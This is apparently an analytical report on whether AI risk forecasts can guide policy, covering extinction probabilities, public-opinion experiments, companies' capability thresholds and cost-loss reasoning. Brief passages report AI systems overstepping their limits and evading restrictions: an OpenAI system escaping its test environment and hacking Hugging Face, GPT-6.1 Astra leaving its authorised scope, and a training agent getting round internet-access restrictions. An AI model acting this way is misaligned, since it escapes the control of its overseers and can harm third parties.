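Some forecasters also estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues against using these numbers in government. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident because they have records of similar drivers. There is no comparable record for extinction caused by AI, and past events such as the industrial revolution reveal little about whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine.

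Scientists can sometimes make forecasts without such a record if they have a reliable theory. No large asteroid has struck in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as size increases. They can then use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has an equivalent theory for AI, so forecasters must rely on judgement.

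Forecasters' judgements differ greatly. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

The sceptics add that a track record could not settle who is right. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is equally good but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the second forecaster's Brier score is worse by only about 0.0000003 on average, so it would take around a trillion forecasts to be confident of the difference. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record while overstating the probability of every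 rare disaster.

Such a bias is easier to find than this suggests. An evaluator could look only at events to which the second forecaster gave 1%. If the events' true probabilities were spread evenly below 1%, about 50 out of 10,000 would happen instead of the expected 100, which would clearly show exaggeration. But nobody has thousands of comparable cases for AI catastrophes, so the sceptics' conclusion about extinction forecasts still holds.

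They also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. They argue that a government needs reasons it can explain to those a policy would burden, such as companies that would have to stop releasing their models openly. They do not object to forecasts of test results or economic effects, because these come true or fail soon enough for forecasters to build up a record.

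A reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, the sceptics can't be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary, or that it would probably increase the risk, as they also claim. The sceptics recommend policies that would do good even if the danger were negligible. The reader asked why governments should not also require policies to work if the danger is high.

The cost-loss rule strengthens this reply, because a government that does nothing is also acting on a view of the odds. Suppose a policy would remove the risk completely. If it cost 0.1% of the harm it prevented, both tournament medians would justify it. If it cost 1%, the experts' median of 3% would justify it, but the superforecasters' 0.38% would not. If it cost 10%, neither would. The disagreement matters only for policies that cost between 0.38% and 3% of the harm, and there the sceptics are right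 that the numbers can't settle the question.

The rule stops being useful if the loss has no limit. Some people count every life that extinction would prevent, including those in the distant future, which lowers the threshold almost to zero. Any estimate above it would then justify almost any cost. The sceptics compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward is reason enough to believe in God. A government that reasoned this way would not need a forecast, because no plausible figure could change its decision.

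Another reader asked what forecasters assume about people's efforts to prevent the disaster when they give a probability. If astronomers were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but that would be a poor reason to stop watching for them. Similarly, a forecaster who gives a 3% risk from AI might already be factoring in future regulation. The reader concluded that the approach was useless for AI, because companies make their systems controllable in order to sell them, so there is no natural case without precautions to compare with.

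Forecasters can avoid defining such a case by making a pair of conditional forecasts, one with a particular policy and one without it. Karger and colleagues asked for such pairs for six economic policies. Without assuming any AI scenario, the median economist expected a retraining programme to add 0.1 percentage points to annual growth in 2025–29 and 0.5 points to participation in 2030. Forecasters could estimate the effect of an AI safety rule on extinction risk in the same way, but both forecasts would still lack the record of past cases that the sceptics ask for.

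## Whether AI forecasts lead anyone to act

Researchers have studied how people respond to storm and flood warnings for decades, but have run only a few experiments on forecasts about AI. In the most relevant one, researchers told people when AI might take their jobs.

### Telling people a date

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment from March 2024 in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in jobs ranging from software engineering to nursing. One of these groups read that this "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, another in 2030 and the third in 2060. The fourth group read no timeline. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, rated their worry and gave their views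 on possible government responses.

*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025) reports in its abstract that shorter AI timelines, with 2026 the nearest date, generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Together, the three groups that read a date were more concerned about technological unemployment than the fourth group, which read none, but they were no more supportive of the policies.

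Of the individual dates, only 2060 raised worry significantly, perhaps because people found it more credible. That explanation calls for caution, because one date's effect can be statistically significant while another's narrowly misses significance, even if the two effects are almost equal. With about 610 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations between two dates, but it was too small to reliably detect slighter differences. A large effect of nearer dates is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

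The early dates may not have surprised anyone. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that in 2023 US adults typically expected the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two years and superintelligence within five. Someone who already expects AGI by 2025 learns little from a forecast of 2026, though they may not expect to lose their job to it.

Each dated text was in effect a deterministic forecast, with no weighted scenarios, no comparison of the impacts of slow and rapid progress, and no advice. The result therefore shows that changing the date in a short text makes little difference to people's attitudes, but it does not show how they would respond to a full forecast. Opinion may also have changed since 2024. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in early 2026, 41% of employed Americans said they were somewhat or very worried about losing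 their job or some of their hours to AI.

### Speeches, incidents and petitions

People's policy preferences do change when they read an argument about AI instead of a forecast date. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement on AI and automation from an invented politician. Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

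These results don't necessarily conflict with Menon and Zhang's. A rise of 6.7 points is about 0.14 standard deviations, which an experiment the size of theirs could easily miss. The statements also explained what AI would do to jobs and promised policies in response, so readers had a reason to connect the problem with government action.

Battiston and colleagues also recorded whether people signed petitions about AI. Almost 43% of the sample said they would sign one of three petitions, but only about 3% of the sample, or roughly one in 14 of those who said they would, signed on the petition website. An official who used the 43% to gauge public pressure would therefore greatly overestimate that pressure. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered people's willingness to sign by about 3 percentage points.

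Campaigners have tested which AI harms to describe. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people and human extinction had the least. They suggest that stories such as *AI 2027* seem unrealistic because people underestimate exponential growth, but they did not compare forecasts. They also judged messages by their potential to mobilise, which is a poor guide to whether readers understand the odds.

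A real incident may persuade people more than a prediction does. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that a consultancy held in July and August 2026. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, about catastrophic risk. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script described how an OpenAI system had escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After hearing this, participants took the future risks more seriously. Most had not known about the incident before.

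Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds too, including an argument about AI making people "dumber", so the incident may not explain the whole difference. Focus groups are also too small to measure an effect. A finding more relevant to forecasters is that participants in the first round supported six proposed policies, such as mandatory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Forecasters may therefore not need to convince people that a disaster is likely when a policy already appeals to them for other reasons.

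### Experts and officials

Short texts made little difference to AI experts either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students. They rated nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", before and after reading a text that took less than five minutes. Field randomly assigned each person an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older essay on dangerous technologies, a vivid account of AI progress in the near future, or an ordinary news article for comparison. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

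Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the survey could reliably detect only large differences between the texts' effects. The respondents also had settled views, and some rejected the reasoning outright. One objected that anyone with scientific training knows that a trend on a graph cannot predict the future. To persuade such a reader, a forecaster would have to defend the assumption that the trend will continue rather than give a more precise date.

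*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports a survey of local policymakers conducted in 2022 and 2023. Of those surveyed, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought they were unlikely to face such decisions soon. The second belief may be the greater obstacle to acting on forecasts, because officials who don't expect to make decisions about AI have little reason to read forecasts about it.

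Nobody appears to have published a study that gave ministers, legislators or civil servants AI forecasts and measured what they did. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the closest experiment, in which researchers emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators in late 2021. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of a man after a facial recognition error, and others gave expert information. Legislators who received a story were 30% more likely to click on a link or accept a webinar invitation than those who received only basic details about the organisation. Expert information had about the same effect.

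That experiment observed real behaviour, which is rare in this field, but clicks are weak evidence of how legislators will vote, and it did not test forecasts. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also engaged much more, so emails may mainly reach officials who already have other ways to learn about AI. Researchers have also surveyed state legislators' attitudes, and *How new issues become polarized* reports early support for AI policy from both parties, but this work did not measure responses to forecasts either.

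The British government gives its officials scenarios without probabilities. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures, from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI disrupts less than expected, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The scenarios leave out any action by the UK government so that departments can test policies against them. The office reports that departments used an earlier set, developed in 2023, to stress-test policies, but this doesn't show that any policy changed as a result.

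The office gives no likelihoods, arguing that calculating probabilities cannot resolve uncertainty this deep. Yet it writes that AI systems "will likely operate even more autonomously" by 2030. If its experts can make that judgement, they could probably also say whether they consider "Take-Off" a remote possibility.

### Capability thresholds as agreed triggers

AI companies have also set triggers, called capability thresholds. A company commits to particular safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as carry out serious cyberattacks. This resembles aid agencies' forecast-based financing, except that the trigger is a test result from an existing model rather than the probability of a future flood.

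Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

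The cost-loss rule offers some support for this change. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, a pause costs Anthropic just as much but prevents far less harm. But every company in a close race could make the same argument, and then none of them would pause. Anthropic could also abandon the pledge on its own when keeping it looked expensive. The flood scheme in Bangladesh was harder to abandon because a separate UN fund had already agreed to pay.

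Anthropic did later stop some work without the pledge. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could check whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the company could still change how it responds.

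OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks include a "High" and a "Critical" level. GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical".

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI found | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra would reach the Critical level | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls |
| 1 September | Astra had reached the Critical level | Planned to limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers |
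| 3 September | No new finding | Began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests |
| Late September | A successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | Shelved the release planned for October |

The August entry comes from Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), and the September classification comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) covers the last decision. Crossing the threshold changed who could use which capabilities, but it delayed the release only briefly, if at all. OpenAI shelved the successor after a different kind of test result, about whether the model followed its instructions.

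In August, OpenAI acted before it was sure, much as a flood agency acts on a 30% forecast. But "cannot rule out" could mean a 2% or a 60% chance, so outsiders cannot judge whether the company moved too early or too late. They also cannot calculate a hit rate from a single crossing. OpenAI paused more work in September because an agent in training got round restrictions on its internet access. None of these steps shows a company responding to an AI timeline forecast.

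A forecast would be more useful for deciding when to start preparing. Suppose a safeguard takes a year to build and must be ready by the time a model can complete an 80-hour software task (about two working weeks). If task length doubles every four months, it will grow eightfold in that year, so work on the safeguard must start when models reach 10 hours. If task length doubles only once a year, work can wait until they reach 40 hours. The Government Office for Science cites a figure of 12 hours for February 2026, at a success rate of about 50%, so on the faster trend a company needed to start before then.

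Companies and governments could therefore use two triggers, with a forecast starting the preparations and a test of the model bringing the safeguard into force. The World Food Programme similarly telephoned households after one threshold was crossed and paid them after another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models under researchers' direction, proposes two signs that long timelines need revising. The first is that AI completes weeks-long software projects by itself, and the second is that it automates more than half of AI research. Outsiders would struggle to check the second because AI companies hold most of the data.

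### Which disagreements matter to a decision

Suppose a labour department is considering two measures, each of which would avoid $100 million of harm if AI progress is rapid. One group of experts gives the rapid scenario a 15% weight and another gives it 35%. All these figures are invented.

| Measure | Cost | Cost-loss ratio | Average gain at 15% | Average gain at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade the benefits system | $10 million | 0.10 | $5 million | $25 million |
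| Set up wage insurance | $25 million | 0.25 | −$10 million | $10 million |

The upgrade pays for itself on average whichever group of experts is right, so the department can approve it without settling their dispute. It should spend its time on the evidence about wage insurance, which is worth its cost only if the second group is right.

The department can also work out how much that evidence is worth. If it thinks each group is equally likely to be right, its own weight on rapid progress is 25%, and wage insurance exactly breaks even. If research showed which group was right, the department could buy the insurance only when the weight was 35%. It would gain $10 million half the time, so the research is worth up to $5 million. The same research would be worth nothing for the upgrade, because no result would change that decision.

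Disagreements about how much harm an action would avoid can matter more than disagreements about the scenario weights. If the upgrade would avoid only $50 million of harm, its cost-loss ratio rises to 0.20, and it no longer pays at a 15% weight. If wage insurance would also avoid $25 million of harm under moderate progress, and that scenario has a weight of 45%, the expected harm avoided rises by about $11 million, which makes the insurance worthwhile even at a 15% weight on rapid progress. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) similarly argues that, for work in general, the case for starting to act doesn't depend on knowing whether AI will destroy jobs, reshape them or create new ones.

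Estimates of the harm differ greatly. In Karger and colleagues' survey, the median economist expected the US economy to grow by 3.3% a year in 2025–29 if AI progress was rapid. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an "extreme change" scenario in which growth reaches 15% a year by 2030 and nearly one in five workers in cognitive occupations, such as management and office work, is unemployed. In its "modest change" scenario, AI raises unemployment by only a tenth of a percentage point. The paper assigns no probabilities to these scenarios.

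The economists' 14% weight on rapid progress isn't directly comparable to the one-in-five figure, because "rapid" describes what AI can do, while "extreme" also assumes that firms use it widely and that displaced workers struggle to change occupation. The chance of extreme change could be well below 14% even if every economist in the survey was right about AI's capabilities.

### A message for one official

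The US Assistant Secretary of Labor for Employment and Training oversees federal support for unemployment insurance and job training. A short forecast for that official might read:

On average, economists give a 47% chance that a panel of experts will judge AI progress by the end of 2030 to be closest to a description of moderate progress, a 39% chance for slow progress and a 14% chance for rapid progress. With moderate progress, AI could do almost all freelance software jobs that take up to five days. With rapid progress, it would outperform every human freelancer. Economists expect about 2 million fewer people to be working or looking for work in 2030 if progress is moderate rather than slow, and about 6 million fewer if it is rapid rather than slow. The recommended response is to ask every state, by 31 March 2027, to test whether it could still pay unemployment claims on time if they doubled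 within six months, and to review this advice at once if claims from office workers rise by a quarter in a year.

The weights and impacts come from Karger and colleagues' survey. Differences in labour force participation are converted into numbers of people using today's population. The advice is untested.

| Part | What supports it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A survey of 69 economists | Any record of accuracy on comparable questions |
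| Impacts | Median forecasts for each scenario | A forecast of unemployment claims, which the advice concerns |
| Advice | A claims test would also help in an ordinary recession | Estimates of its cost and of the hardship it would prevent |
| Trigger for a review | Sarma and colleagues' case for observable indicators | Evidence that a rise of a quarter is the right level |
| The whole message | Experiments on separate parts of hazard warnings | Any test on officials |

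The most serious gap is that the forecast impacts don't include unemployment claims. Someone who gives up looking for work leaves the labour force but usually can't claim unemployment benefit, so states can't tell from a fall of 6 million in participation how many extra claims they would receive. Forecasters could fix this by asking economists about claims directly, which would add a few minutes to the survey and give the official a usable number.

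Comparing versions of the message would be harder. If researchers sent one version to 25 state agencies and another to the other 25, they could reliably detect a difference in how many agencies ran the test only if it was about 40 percentage points or more. A trial among local officials would have more participants, and researchers have already randomised emails to state legislators on that scale. They should record whether each office ran the test by the deadline, because intentions have been a poor guide to action elsewhere.

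### How AI differs from floods and earthquakes

AI forecasters lack the regular feedback that weather forecasters get, except on near-term questions such as test scores or company revenue. Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short-term, precise questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones. They also cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Earthquake forecasters also get little feedback on the largest earthquakes, but they can check their models against thousands of smaller ones.

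AI forecasters use definitions that sound alike but give very different dates. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues report that wording alone can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. A message about AI therefore needs to name a task and a test, so that forecasters and readers can agree on what it means, as they can with a flood forecast of 52 feet at a particular gauge.

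People know much more about how to protect themselves from a flood than from the effects of AI. They can move their cattle, put up barriers or leave. A nurse who reads that AI may replace her in 2030 has no equivalent step, and retraining for an occupation that AI automates next could leave her worse off. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that AI's social effects are harder to predict than its capabilities. Most observers did not foresee the harm that flattering chatbots would do to some users, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI has not happened. Advice on AI is therefore more reliable when it recommends steps that would help in several scenarios, such as preparing the benefits system to cope with a surge in claims.

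Readers have more reason to ask about an AI forecaster's interests than a weather forecaster's. A national weather service doesn't profit from predicting storms, though its staff may shade a forecast to avoid blame. Some prominent AI forecasts come from companies that need investors, and others from campaigners who want regulation. Company money can also affect measurements of AI progress. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Mathematicians who contributed to the test learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its model's results. Such interests are a reason to give more weight to forecasts whose methods and past scores outsiders can check, but they don't prove a forecast wrong, and AI companies know things that outsiders don't.

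Publishing an AI forecast can change the outcome it predicts. By contrast, a hurricane forecast can prompt an evacuation that reduces deaths, but it cannot change the storm's course. Forecasts of fast AI progress may attract money and staff, which speeds it up, or lead to rules that slow it down. Sarma and colleagues compare this to Moore's law, which began as an observation about the growth in the number of transistors on a chip and became a target for the whole industry.

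Suppose forecasters give a 30% chance that an AI system will cause a serious accident by 2030, and governments respond with rules that cut the chance to 10%. If no accident follows, the forecast may look like a false alarm even though it helped lower the risk. If companies instead take the forecast as a sign that rivals are close to a breakthrough, they may hurry, and the chance could rise to 40%. In either case, two conditional forecasts, one with the rules and one without, would be clearer than a single probability.
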